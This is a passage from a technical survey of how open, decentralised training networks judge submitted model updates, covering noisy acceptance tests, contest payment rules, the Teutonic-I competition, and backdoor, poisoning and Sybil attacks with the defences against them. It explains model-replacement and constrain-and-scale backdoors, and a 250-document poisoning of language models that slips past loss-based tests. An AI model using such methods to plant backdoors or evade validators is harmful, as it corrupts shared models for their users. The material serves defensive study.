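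Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, tried this on real training runs. They study open contests in which anyone can submit a change to a shared solution, and each accepted version becomes the base for the next. Their test case was a small language model that trains for five minutes on a desktop computer. They renamed one variable in the training code, which cannot affect the result, and compared 20 runs of the renamed code with 20 fresh runs of the original. The renamed code won 8 of the 20 comparisons, which is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 19 to 64 per cent, including one half. At $100 for each thousandth of a bit per byte (1 mbpb) of improvement, the contest would have paid $8,480 for the renamed code.

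The noise in this experiment comes from retraining the model with a different random starting point. Validators who receive finished parameters don't retrain, so their noise comes from the choice of test data, but the same arithmetic applies. If a single run has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the validator averages $m$ runs for each model, the difference between the averages has standard deviation $s = \sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. A change with no effect then appears to beat the current model by more than $\delta$ with probability $1 - N(\delta/s)$, where $N$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

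Zanolini and Le measured a $\sigma$ of 37.9 mbpb across several training recipes and used a margin of 30.9 mbpb with three runs per side. The table gives the formula's results for that design and two others at the same noise level.

| True effect of the change | Accepted with one run a side, no margin | Accepted with three runs a side, margin 30.9 | Accepted with twelve runs a side, margin 30.9 |
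|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mbpb worse | 29% | 2.5% | under 0.01% |
| None | 50% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 20 mbpb better | 65% | 36% | 24% |
| 60 mbpb better | 87% | 83% | 97% |

Voting also helps once there is a margin. If five independent validators each accept a useless change 16 per cent of the time, a majority of them will accept it about 3 per cent of the time.

A margin also rejects some real improvements, and a gain smaller than the margin becomes less likely to pass as the number of runs grows. In a federated system, three clients might each improve the model by 20 mbpb and be rejected one by one, although the average of their updates would pass. The size of the margin also has to suit the noise. The unmodified recipe alone has a $\sigma$ of 16.3 mbpb, and at that level the three-run design accepts only 1 per cent of useless changes. A network can avoid guessing the noise in advance by estimating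 it from the test results and requiring the lower confidence bound of the gain, rather than its average, to clear the margin. This guards against both the slow decline that a tolerance permits and the chance acceptances of the any-improvement rule.

All of these pass marks compare the new model with the current one, so each model can beat its predecessor while an attacker prevents most of the progress that honest clients would have made. Fang and colleagues attacked every round of training, and the shared model's training error still fell until training converged. An operator waiting for a sudden rise in error before returning to an earlier model would have seen nothing unusual. They also tried keeping the shared model with the lowest test error from the whole run. With the median as the averaging rule, that model had an error rate of 0.11 under attack, compared with 0.06 without an attack.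 With Krum, the error rate was 0.69 under attack, compared with 0.10 without.

### Lucky records and lucky payments

A network can save work by storing the incumbent's score instead of retesting the incumbent for each challenger. The stored score tends to be too high because the incumbent won partly through a lucky run, an effect known as the winner's curse. In one of Zanolini and Le's simulated contests, the runs that decided acceptance showed a total gain of 6,974 mbpb, but the true gain was 3,194.

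An inflated record makes later decisions less accurate. Suppose the incumbent's true score is 100, each run has a standard deviation of 2, and a lucky run has set the recorded score at 104. A challenger with a true score of 102 beats the record only 16 per cent of the time, but would beat a fresh run of the incumbent 76 per cent of the time. A submitter can also raise the score that everyone else must beat by submitting copies of the incumbent until one gets a lucky score. Zanolini and Le prove that such copies don't change anyone else's chances of acceptance or pay if honest validators rerun the incumbent for every comparison. The proof does not cover the QSB contest, in which participants speed up a defence of Bitcoin against quantum computers, because its organisers compare one fresh run of each candidate with a stored best score.

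Paying for measured gains gives participants a reason to submit useless changes and hope for a lucky score. If a contest pays only for measured gains above 50 mbpb on the three-run test, a useless change still qualifies about 5 per cent of the time. A higher bar makes lucky wins rarer but doesn't rule them out, because a useless change can occasionally produce any score that a good one can. Zanolini and Le prove that if the noise has no upper limit, any payment rule that never pays a negative amount and sometimes rewards real work must also pay something, on average, for a change that does nothing. A sponsor could try to take the money back later, but participants can abandon an identity that costs nothing to create.

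They propose charging a fee for each submission instead, and paying for accepted changes according to fresh runs that played no part in the decision. The fee has to cover what luck earns per attempt:

$$b = p_0\,\lambda\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance that a useless change passes, $\lambda$ is the price per mbpb, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the gain measured in the fresh runs. In the simulation, a useless change passes 15.9 per cent of the time and then earns about $389 on average at $31.47 per mbpb, so the fee comes to $61.78. If the sponsor refunds the fee on acceptance, it has to be $73.46, because only rejected submissions pay it.

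A simulated cheat who submitted 100 copies of the current model made $16,707 when the runs that decided the contest also set the payment, and $6,172 when fresh runs set it. With the fee added, the cheat lost $5.48, which is within the simulation's error of zero. Honest participants paid $123.55 in fees and received an average of $1,005 in rewards, but the prize fund still ended below zero in 35 to 42 per cent of simulated contests.

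The guarantee assumes honest validators, independent and normally distributed errors, a maximum number of attempts and a limit on the noise of any submission. Zanolini and Le regard the noise limit as the weakest assumption, because it applies to code that participants write themselves. When the useless submissions were twice as noisy as the fee allowed for, the cheat made $10,036.

### Teutonic-I and its 2,163 duels

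Bittensor, a blockchain network divided into subnets that pay participants in its own token for tasks such as training models, has used pass marks of this kind. Macrocosmos' *LLM pretraining* (2024) describes the rule on Subnet 9, where participants called miners uploaded complete language models and validators compared them on batches of text. A newer model won a batch only if its loss was below $(1-\epsilon)$ times the older model's loss. All the models were public, so without this margin a miner could have downloaded the best one, changed it slightly and taken the reward. Validators sampled the batches at random from a very large public dataset at test time, because miners would have memorised a fixed test set. They also gave an infinite loss to any model that produced repetitive text. The margin $\epsilon$ was constant, regardless of how much the results varied.

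In the summer of 2026, a competition on Subnet 3 added a confidence bound. Its result was dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters. From 2 June to 10 August, miners trained challengers to the current best model, the king, using any data and hardware they liked. Each duel between a challenger and the king went as follows:

1. The evaluator picked a set of text sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, and ran both models on the same ones. A token is a word or a piece of a word.
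2. For each sequence, it subtracted the challenger's loss from the king's. A positive difference meant that the challenger predicted that text better.
3. It drew a random sample of these differences, with replacement, and took the mean. It did this 10,000 times, a procedure called a bootstrap.
4. The spread of the 10,000 means gave a lower confidence bound for the true improvement. At the default significance level of 0.001, this is roughly the tenth lowest of the means.
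5. The challenger became king only if the bound exceeded 0.0015, which corresponds to a perplexity about 0.15 per cent lower. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

Testing both models on the same sequences removes most of the noise from the comparison. Suppose the current model's losses on three sequences are 1.50, 3.20 and 2.10, and the new model's are 1.48, 3.19 and 2.07. The losses vary a lot because some sequences are harder to predict than others, but the differences between the models are only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03. If these spreads held over 10,000 sequences, the standard error of the measured improvement would be about 0.0001 with shared sequences and 0.012 with separate ones, so an improvement of 0.0015 would be detectable only with shared sequences.

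The minimum improvement guards against challengers profiting from copies of the king with tiny changes. With enough text, a challenger that is better by 0.0001 could pass a test that only required a confidence bound above zero. The bound guards against challengers that got lucky on a small sample. The bootstrap also estimates the noise from the duel itself, so a challenger with erratic results needs a larger average gain. This addresses the problem that made Zanolini and Le's fee fail, although a bootstrap can underestimate the risk when a few extreme sequences dominate the average.

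The competition ran 2,163 duels and replaced the king 203 times. If every challenger had been useless, a false-win rate of 0.001 would have led to about two expected replacements. That is an upper estimate, because a challenger also has to overcome the margin of 0.0015. If the duels were independent, seven or more false wins would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. Even if the bootstrap's false-win rate were ten times its nominal level, luck would explain only about 22 of the 203 replacements. With one run a side and no margin, useless challengers would have won about 1,080 duels.

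Almost all of the replacements were therefore real improvements on the text that the evaluator used at the time. Their gains cannot simply be added up, because the evaluator drew its text from a mixture of 12 datasets, which the organisers adjusted as the models improved. So the 203 wins of more than 0.0015 each do not show that the loss fell by at least 0.30 in total.

The sum of measured gains can be positive even when the model has not improved. Suppose the test text is all web pages, and a challenger lowers the loss on web pages by 0.02 but raises it on computer code by 0.05. It wins with a measured gain of 0.02. The organisers then change the mixture to half web pages and half code. The next challenger lowers the loss on code by 0.05 and raises it on web pages by 0.02, so it also wins, with a measured gain of $0.5 \times 0.05 - 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.015$. The two gains add up to 0.035,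 yet the model's loss on each kind of text is the same as before the first duel.

The best model of the competition was the 191st king, chosen on 1 August, although twelve more challengers won after it. dendriteholdings does not give the measure behind that choice, but when the test keeps changing, a later king can be worse than an earlier one even if each king beat the one before it. A fixed test avoids this problem as long as miners don't train on it. Teutonic-I averaged 62.28 per cent across 11 public benchmarks, compared with 57.55 per cent for Covenant 72B, a much larger model. A network could also test the current king against several earlier ones on the same fresh text to see how much of the progress had lasted.

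### Who picks the test data

Even a strict threshold fails if the submitter can choose the test sequences. The Teutonic evaluator derived its sequences from the mixture then in use and the hash of the block that recorded the submission. A miner could not know the hash before submitting, and anyone could recompute the selection afterwards. Block producers may have some influence over the hash, as they may in committee draws that use one, but ordinary miners have none.

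A contest outside machine learning shows what can go wrong when the hash comes from the submission itself. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, launched by Eigen Labs in May 2026, to shrink a quantum circuit that adds two points on an elliptic curve. Bitcoin's signatures rely on the same curve, and a quantum computer attacking them would use much of its computation for such additions. The score is the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of resource-intensive gates, and lower is better. As in the Teutonic competition, each accepted submission became a public base for the next.

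The evaluator checked each circuit on 9,024 inputs generated from a hash of the circuit, so nobody could know the inputs before settling on a circuit. But submitters could compute the hash themselves before submitting, and the format let them encode a 48-bit number in the placement of gate pairs that cancel each other out. Changing this number changed the hash but not what the circuit computed. A submitter could therefore try many numbers, see which inputs each produced, and submit the version with the most favourable set.

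Favourable inputs helped in two ways. The evaluator measured the average gate count on the same inputs, so a lucky set lowered the score. A lucky set could also hide errors. Many circuits saved gates by giving wrong answers on a small fraction of inputs, and the evaluator rejected any circuit that failed on even one of the 9,024. If a circuit's error rate is $\varepsilon$, a random set contains no failures with probability

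$$(1-\varepsilon)^{9024}$$

If a circuit fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs, its submitter needs about 8,300 tries on average to find a set of 9,024 random inputs with no failures. At 0.2 per cent, the submitter needs about 70 million tries, and at 1 per cent more than $2^{128}$, far beyond what 48 bits allow. Submitters could therefore hide small error rates but not large ones. Long and colleagues tested an adapted version of the best circuit on 100,000 random inputs. It failed on 0.19 per cent of them, and they could detect no difference between its error rate and the original's. At that rate, a submitter would find a set with no failures about once in 31 million tries.

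They also audited 400 accepted submissions by comparing the circuits, because the submitters' descriptions were often unreliable. In 19 (4.8 per cent), the main change was a new number, known as a reroll, and the circuit was no better. About half of the audited submissions combined a reroll with a real change. To measure how much of the progress was genuine, they tested a sample of 42 submissions on the same 50,000 inputs and adjusted each score for the circuit's error rate. The adjusted scores stayed close to the official ones throughout the competition, in which the best score fell by 86.1 per cent. Rerolls won places on the leaderboard but account for little of the overall gain. A complete attack on Bitcoin's signatures would need 28 additions in a row, and once errors had accumulated over all 28, some of the apparent improvements shrank or reversed.

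Zanolini and Le recommend drawing the inputs after submission, from randomness that the submitter cannot search for a favourable draw. The Teutonic block hash meets this condition for ordinary miners, who can see a new set of sequences only by resubmitting and fighting another duel. But each resubmission gives a miner another chance of a false win. A miner who could enter a useless model 1,000 times, with a 0.001 chance of a false win each time, would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A network that tests on fresh data therefore still needs a fee or a limit on attempts, and a limit works only if the miner cannot return under another name.

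## Which poisoned updates pass the test?

A margin, fresh test data and a limit on attempts make it likely that an accepted model is better on average. But the average covers only the inputs in the test. An attacker can change the model's behaviour on other inputs while preserving it on those, and a vote based on accuracy or loss will miss the change.

### What an average leaves out

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, write the goal of a backdoor attacker as

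$$f(x, G^{*}) = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } x \in I \\ f(x, G) & \text{if } x \notin I \end{cases}$$

Here $G$ is the model that clean training would have produced, $G^{*}$ is the poisoned one, $I$ is the set of inputs containing the trigger, and $T$ is the answer the attacker wants. If the test data contain nothing from $I$, the two models get the same score, however large the test set is and however many validators vote. Suppose the trigger occurs naturally in one photograph in 100,000. A test set of 1,000 photographs has about a 1 per cent chance of including the trigger, and one wrong answer lowers the measured accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, about a tenth of the standard error.

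The model-replacement attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues published in 2018 comes close to this ideal. Suppose the network averages ten updates to the incumbent $G$. To replace $G$ with a backdoored model $X$, the attacker submits

$$L = G + 10\,(X - G)$$

Late in training the other nine updates are small and roughly cancel, so the average lands close to $X$, whose ordinary accuracy is fine. Voters who test the combined model would therefore see nothing wrong, but the submission alone would probably score badly because it is ten times as far from the incumbent as $X$ is. Testing updates separately gives a committee a better chance against this attack, but not against the slower one in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, whose mildly poisoned updates don't need to be enlarged.

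Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works for at least one round, even if other attempts fail. A small amount of remaining poison can also be enough to make a backdoor work. In one *FLShield* (2023) experiment, attackers contributed only 8.6 per cent of the final average, yet the backdoor worked on 51 per cent of trigger images. That version averaged models that each represented several updates. When the system averaged the accepted updates individually, the figure was 0.43 per cent.

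### A few hundred poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small attacker can poison a language model even when it trains on billions of tokens. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

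The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and its ordinary behaviour barely changed. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's, and some were slightly higher.

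These results expose a weakness in loss-based tests such as the one in the Teutonic competition, where a challenger had to beat the king's loss by 0.0015. A miner could train a truly better challenger on data that included 250 poisoned documents and win on loss. Even if the evaluator's text contained poisoned documents at the same rate as the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, and the two models' losses differed by 10 on every poisoned token, the gap between their average losses would change by only 0.000016, about a hundredth of the margin. That change would also favour the backdoored model, because it has learned to predict gibberish after the trigger.

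The miner who submits a poisoned update is not necessarily the attacker. Souly and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who plant poisoned documents on the public web, where an honest miner could collect them by accident. Slashing that miner's stake would punish the wrong person, and the attacker would have no stake to lose.

The experiments do not show that such a backdoor would survive in a shared model, because Souly and colleagues trained each model in one place and did not measure how far averaging with honest clients would weaken it. Further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also tested simple behaviours, and a more complex one might need more documents. However, a competition like Teutonic adopts the winner's parameters whole, so nothing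 weakens the backdoor until the next miner trains the model further.

### Checking errors class by class

Real backdoors often have side effects. A model that has learned to label cars with racing stripes as birds may also mislabel a few ordinary cars. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses such mistakes to detect backdoors. In each round, the server that runs the training sends the combined model to ten randomly chosen clients, who check it on their private data.

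Each client computes two error rates for every class $y$: the share of its data that belongs to $y$ but that the model mislabels, and the share that the model wrongly labels as $y$. It then records the change in each rate since the previous model, which gives 20 numbers for a ten-class task. Suppose a client holds 100 images of each of ten classes, and the new model mislabels three more cars as birds. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls from 90.0 to 89.7 per cent, which looks like noise. But the errors on cars rise from 10 to 13, and the images wrongly labelled as birds from 8 to 11. If neither count has moved by more than one in recent rounds, a jump of three stands out.

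The client uses the local outlier factor to measure how unusual the jump is. This factor compares a point's distance from its neighbours with the neighbours' distances from each other. The client objects if the factor is higher than the average for recently accepted models. If there are five or more objections, the server keeps the old model.

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and handwritten characters. A single attacker used model replacement, and the clients who checked the model had no trigger images. With a history of 20 accepted models and a quorum of five, client voting caught every attack on both datasets in the main experiments. It rejected 2 to 3 per cent of clean models on the photographs and none on the characters. When the server checked the model alone, it rejected 11 to 19 per cent of the clean photograph models. With a history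 of only ten models, BaFFLe missed every attack on the characters, and with 30, client voting missed between 20 and 60 per cent of attacks on the photographs.

Dishonest voters make the quorum hard to set. If three of the ten voters are hostile and 60 per cent of the seven honest ones notice a backdoor, the model draws about four objections. Stopping it therefore takes a quorum of four or fewer, but with a quorum of four, the three hostile voters can block a clean model if one honest voter objects by mistake. Andreina and colleagues estimate that the system tolerates up to three hostile clients in ten if 40 per cent of honest voters misjudge the model. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it in an experiment with lying voters.

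The tests also included an attacker who knew the method and adjusted the poisoned model until it raised no alarm on the attacker's own data. Client voting missed 11 per cent of these attacks in one of three data splits and none in the other two, while the server alone missed 33 per cent in two of the three. The attacker did not have the other clients' data, so could not tune the model to it.

Rieger and colleagues later got past BaFFLe with constrain-and-scale, another technique from Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The attacker trains on a weighted sum of two objectives, one for doing both the ordinary task and the backdoor well, and one for staying close to a normal model:

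$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}}$$

The backdoor worked on 80 per cent of trigger images despite BaFFLe. Rieger and colleagues explain that BaFFLe examines only the model's final answers, which any attacker will try to keep normal. Their test was hard for BaFFLe, because they started its history at round 100 and allowed it 30 clean rounds. Andreina and colleagues had waited until the model began to stabilise, after about 500 rounds, because error rates swing widely before then. Rieger and colleagues were also comparing BaFFLe with their own defence.

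Their defence, CrowdGuard, has clients compare activity in the model's hidden layers, where they argue a backdoor must leave some trace. It caught every poisoned model in almost all their tests, even when 49 per cent of clients were malicious, and never rejected a clean one. The one exception was the first round of training from random parameters, when it accepted every model but the backdoor did not take hold. CrowdGuard needs an honest majority, a server, and processors with secure enclaves, which run code that the computer's owner cannot inspect or alter. Strangers who lend spare computers may not have these processors.

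### Public and private test data

BaFFLe's private test data make it harder for attackers to tune their updates to pass. The reputation system of Jia and colleagues instead tests updates on a public benchmark of 5,000 images set aside from the CIFAR-10 training data. At least three evaluators check whether a client's update improves accuracy, each on a separate part of the benchmark, and the majority decides. A public hash-based schedule assigns the parts, so evaluators can't choose their own images.

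The schedule does not stop a client from training on all 5,000 images. An update that memorises them will improve the score on every part, regardless of its effect on other images. Clients can also overfit without training on the images. Suppose a client tests 100 useless changes locally, and chance alone gives their measured gains a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of them will show a gain of about 0.75 points on the benchmark. Evaluators will tend to confirm this gain because they use the same images, but on new images the change would bring no gain on average. Jia and colleagues keep another 10,000 images for reporting final accuracy. Overfitting would lower that accuracy, but it is measured only after the votes.

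Using three evaluators does not guarantee a better decision than using one. If each is wrong 15 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. But evaluators who share images and software tend to make the same mistakes, and Jia and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 17 per cent on the error rate of their own system.

Anyone can repeat an evaluation on a public benchmark and expose a false report, but with private data nobody can tell whether a validator measured badly, had unusual data or lied.

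### PoCQ and votes that others can check

PoCQ, from Abed and colleagues, avoids the choice by using no test data at all. Its validators compare updates with each other and publish the measurements behind every vote. A round works as follows:

1. **Commit:** each node signs and publishes the hash of its update and the size of its change to each of the model's four weight matrices.
2. **Assign:** the hash of the previous block determines which four to six validators will judge each update. Anyone can recompute the assignment.
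3. **Reveal:** after the ledger has closed the list, the node sends its update to those validators, who check it against the published hash and sizes.
4. **Size test:** the validator takes the other updates it holds, including its own, and finds the median size for each matrix. It flags a matrix if the candidate's size is more than 2.5 times or less than 0.1 times the median. Two flags out of four fail the update.
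5. **Direction test:** the validator takes the median of the same updates, parameter by parameter, and computes its cosine similarity with the candidate. This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Anything below −0.1 fails.
6. **Vote:** the validator votes to accept only if the update passes both tests, and publishes its vote with the four ratios and the cosine. The network accepts the update if validators with more than half of the reputation vote for it.

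Suppose the median sizes are 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 and 0.5. The office that scans only sevens submits an update with sizes 1.2, 2.1, 4.4 and 1.6. The last is flagged because it is 3.2 times the median, but one flag is not enough to reject the update. An attacker who adds heavy noise might submit an update with sizes 3, 6, 12 and 4, all of which are flagged. Sign flipping leaves all four sizes unchanged but turns a cosine of 0.23 into −0.23, which fails the direction test.

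Any node can repeat the size test from the ledger, because the sizes and assignments are public. Repeating the direction test requires the updates themselves, so PoCQ lets a node whose update was rejected challenge a validator to disclose the updates it used. The hashes prevent the validator from substituting different ones, and anyone can then recompute the cosine. A validator that does not respond fails the challenge, and a node that challenges without cause loses reputation.

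PoCQ permanently removes a node only for violations that can be proved from the ledger. These are submitting an update that does not match its published hash or sizes, resubmitting an old update, copying another node's update, and casting a vote that contradicts the node's own published numbers. Honest nodes with unusual data can also fail the size and direction tests, so repeated failures of those tests lead only to a suspension. The first suspension lasts five rounds, and the length doubles with each repeat.

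The challenge has two weaknesses. First, updates can leak information about the data behind them, as Andreina and colleagues point out, so a challenge among hospitals would expose other hospitals' updates to settle one dispute. Second, only a rejected node can challenge. If a validator publishes a false cosine to let an accomplice's sign-flipped update through, the update will still pass the size test and nobody will have the right to demand proof, so the other validators will have to outvote the dishonest one.

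Abed and colleagues tested dishonest votes by having three, six or nine of 20 nodes vote against every update they judged. PoCQ removed all of them and no honest nodes, because their votes contradicted the cosines they had published. If a node also published a false cosine to match its vote, only a challenge could expose it. PoCQ also caught every node that replayed or copied an update exactly. When the nodes changed the update slightly, it caught two of four replayers and none of four copiers, though the copiers did no measurable harm to accuracy.

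### How PoCQ, VBFL and LBFL compare

Abed and colleagues compared PoCQ with two other blockchain designs, VBFL and LBFL. LBFL's committee retrains each update for one pass and also counts the declared dataset sizes and training passes that Abed and colleagues criticise. The simulation ran for 50 rounds on the PathMNIST colon-tissue images, with four of the 20 nodes hostile. The table gives results for unevenly spread data. An update counts as excluded if the vote rejected it or its sender was banned or suspended at the time.

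| Attack | Attackers' updates excluded: PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL | Honest updates excluded: PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.5% | 10.4% | 80.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.0% | 51.1% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 4.9% | 77.3% |
| Sign flipping | 91.0% | 68.6% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 79.1% |
| LIE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 7.8% | 72.6% |
| Min-Max | 5.0% | 25.0% | 96.4% | 0.7% | 7.8% | 77.8% |
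| Fang | 7.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 10.1% | 75.8% |

LBFL rejected more than 90 per cent of attackers' updates in three of the five attacks, but it also rejected about three quarters of honest updates in every attack. Four of the 20 nodes are hostile, so if updates were rejected at random, 20 per cent of the rejected updates would come from attackers. Over the five attacks, attackers' updates made up an average of 18 per cent of LBFL's rejections, compared with 39 per cent for VBFL and 58 per cent for PoCQ.

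The false rejections come from the way VBFL and LBFL measure accuracy. Chen and colleagues, who designed VBFL, first had validators compare each update with the incumbent model. Even honest updates scored lower, because a model that one client has just trained alone is much less accurate than the average of many clients' models, and no threshold separated them from the attackers' updates. Chen and colleagues then had each validator compare updates with a copy it trains itself. But when data are uneven, a validator whose images are mostly of one class trains a copy that does well on that class, and an honest update from elsewhere seems inaccurate by comparison. At the published settings, VBFL and LBFL rejected so many honest updates on the uneven data that training stopped, which is why Abed and colleagues loosened the thresholds.

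Rejecting honest updates substantially reduced accuracy only when the data were uneven. Without an attack, LBFL reached 71.0 per cent accuracy on the uneven data, compared with 77.6 for both PoCQ and plain averaging. On evenly spread data, VBFL excluded 40 per cent of honest updates and LBFL 50 per cent, but both stayed within half a point of plain averaging because the remaining clients had similar images.

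VBFL also missed every Gaussian attack on evenly spread data. Abed and colleagues attribute this to validators retraining the candidate model, because one pass on representative data repairs random noise. But in Chen and colleagues' published algorithm, the validator tests the submitted model as received and retrains only its own copy, so the result may depend on how Abed and colleagues rebuilt the system.

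### Where PoCQ fails

PoCQ caught none of the LIE updates on uneven data. It measures each update's cosine with the median direction, which averaged 0.69 for LIE updates and 0.23 for honest ones. LIE starts from the average of the honest updates, in which differences between clients cancel out. For example, honest updates of (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0). Each has a cosine of 0.45 with that average, while an attacker's update of (1, 0.3) has a cosine of 0.96. Any minimum cosine high enough to reject the attacker would also reject both honest nodes.

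With four attackers, the missed updates did little damage. Under LIE, PoCQ reached 76.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.6 without an attack, and plain averaging reached 77.0. PoCQ also missed most Min-Max and Fang updates and lost 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. Abed and colleagues expect these attacks to do more harm as the share of attackers grows, but they tested more attackers only with Gaussian noise and sign flipping.

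In a further experiment, six nodes voted against everything while four others used the Fang attack. PoCQ removed the six dishonest voters but not the four poisoners, and it suspended four honest nodes. Together, the removals and suspensions doubled the poisoners' share of active nodes from 20 to 40 per cent (four of ten), and accuracy fell to 67.7 per cent.

Weak noise also gets through. PoCQ excluded 13 per cent of the attackers' updates at a noise scale of 0.002 and 93 per cent at 0.004. In Abed and colleagues' own results, accuracy was 74.7 per cent at the weakest noise level, 0.0005, and 77.6 per cent without an attack, which casts doubt on their argument that noise too weak to detect is too weak to matter. Either weak noise does some harm, or results vary by about three points from run to run. If they vary that much, PoCQ's lead of 0.7 points over VBFL, in averages based on one run per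 attack, is meaningless.

Sign flipping shows the limit most clearly. With eight attackers among 20 nodes, PoCQ's accuracy was 77.6 per cent and it excluded 11 per cent of honest updates. With ten, its accuracy fell to 13.2 per cent and it excluded 96 per cent of honest updates. Accuracy also fell to 18.6 per cent for VBFL and 4.7 per cent for LBFL. Heavy noise from 11 attackers lowered PoCQ's accuracy only to 73.1 per cent, because each attacker's noise points in a different direction. Sign flippers all pull the median the same way.

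A rough calculation shows how the collapse starts. An honest validator compares an honest update with the median of about five others, including its own. If the other four are drawn at random, attackers supply at least three of the five 2 per cent of the time when the network has four attackers, 21 per cent with eight and 38 per cent with ten. The median is then mostly reversed, and the validator may reject the honest update. PoCQ suspends honest nodes after repeated rejections, which raises the attackers' share of the remaining nodes and makes further rejections more likely. Larger committees did not help, since they draw on the same population.

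None of the five attacks plants a backdoor. An attacker who trains honestly on nearly all its data and adds a few poisoned examples may produce an update of ordinary size and direction. PoCQ has no obvious way to detect such an update because it never tests the model's behaviour.

### Missed attacks and false rejections

In any of these tests, a stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but rejects more honest updates. On the photographs, when BaFFLe's quorum required more than seven objections out of ten to reject a model, more backdoors got through, and when it required fewer than five, more clean models were rejected. PoCQ's limits are loose enough that almost all honest updates pass, but informed attackers are expected to pass too. LBFL is strict enough to stop most Min-Max updates, but it also discards most of the network's honest work.

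Whether a strict or lenient test is better depends on the attack and the data. If honest clients have similar data, a strict test wastes some of their work but loses little knowledge. If one hospital has the only examples of a rare disease, repeatedly rejecting its updates keeps that disease out of the model, and a low average rate of false rejections can hide this. A lenient test is safe against mild noise, which averaging dilutes, but not against a backdoor that needs only one accepted update. If a test catches 93 per cent of such updates and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 20 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Suspensions reduce the number of attempts per identity, so the attacker's chances also depend on how many identities it can run.

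## How much can an attacker gain by using many identities?

On most open networks, an identity is a pair of cryptographic keys, which any computer can generate in a fraction of a second. An attacker whose update has a 7 per cent chance of passing a test can register more clients and try again, and if it controls enough validators, it can approve its own updates. The attacker's gain depends on what each identity costs and on how the network allocates votes, weight in the average and pay to identities.

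### Why an open network cannot count its members

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gives the standard argument that members of a network of strangers cannot tell how many parties it contains. They see only the identities they exchange messages with, not the people or machines behind them. To check whether two identities belong to different parties, a member can ask a trusted authority, test the identities directly, or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them.

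A direct test has to require something that one party could not do alone. For example, the network can send each identity a puzzle that takes many guesses to solve and one step to check, and accept only answers that arrive within a time limit. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so a party with 50 times that machine's computing power can answer for 50 identities. If the network also has 100 honest members, those 50 identities make up a third of the total, and PBFT can tolerate only less than a third.

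The network must also test all identities at the same time. If it tests newcomers as they arrive, one machine can solve a puzzle under each name in turn, without limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the network can give each identity unique data to store and repeatedly request random excerpts. But these tests work only if the data fill most of the disk, which leaves little room for useful work.

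Vouching lets an attacker gain more identities. If ten accepted identities are enough to admit another, an attacker who controls ten can admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with no extra resources can gain identities if honest members run their tests at different times. If there are 100 honest members, it can present a different identity to each group of ten, pass the ten tests one after another, and end up with ten identities that each have ten honest vouchers.

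Douceur concludes that a network without an authority needs its members to have nearly equal resources, every member to test all identities simultaneously, and each newcomer to be vouched for by more members than are faulty. Large networks cannot meet these conditions. Some systems that seem to manage without an authority depend on a hidden one. For instance, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisations that allocate the addresses.

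### Votes, averaging weight and pay

Extra identities help an attacker only if the network gives more influence to participants who hold more of them. Voting is the simplest case. Suppose 20 honest validators share a network with an attacker that runs five, and each round draws a committee of five by lot. The attacker holds 20 per cent of the identities and wins a majority in 3.8 per cent of rounds. If it registers 15 more, it holds half of the identities and wins a majority in half of the rounds.

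Using many identities also gives an attacker more weight in the average. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. They then added attackers who held 1s labelled as 7s. The final model read 35.9 per cent of 1s as 7s with one attacker and 96.2 per cent with two. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2 to 88.8 per cent. Two attackers were enough because only one honest client had any 1s. An attacker who targets a rare class therefore has to outnumber only the clients who hold it.

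False claims about data size have the same effect as extra identities. If ten honest clients each hold 1,000 examples, five Sybils that each declare 1,000 get a third of the weight, and so does a single attacker who declares 5,000. Fung and colleagues point out that an attacker can inflate its count by generating examples or copying its own. A cap on declared size stops the single attacker but not the five Sybils. If the network could verify sizes, splitting a real dataset among several identities would gain nothing, since the parts would together have the same weight as the whole.

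Rewards favour extra identities whenever part of the pay is fixed per participant. Zanolini and Le give the example of a $600 pool shared equally by everyone who improves a score by at least 3 points. A solver who improves it by 6 points and has one qualifying rival gets $300. If the solver instead submits the work under two names, with 3 points each, they get $400 in total.

### How splitting changes influence

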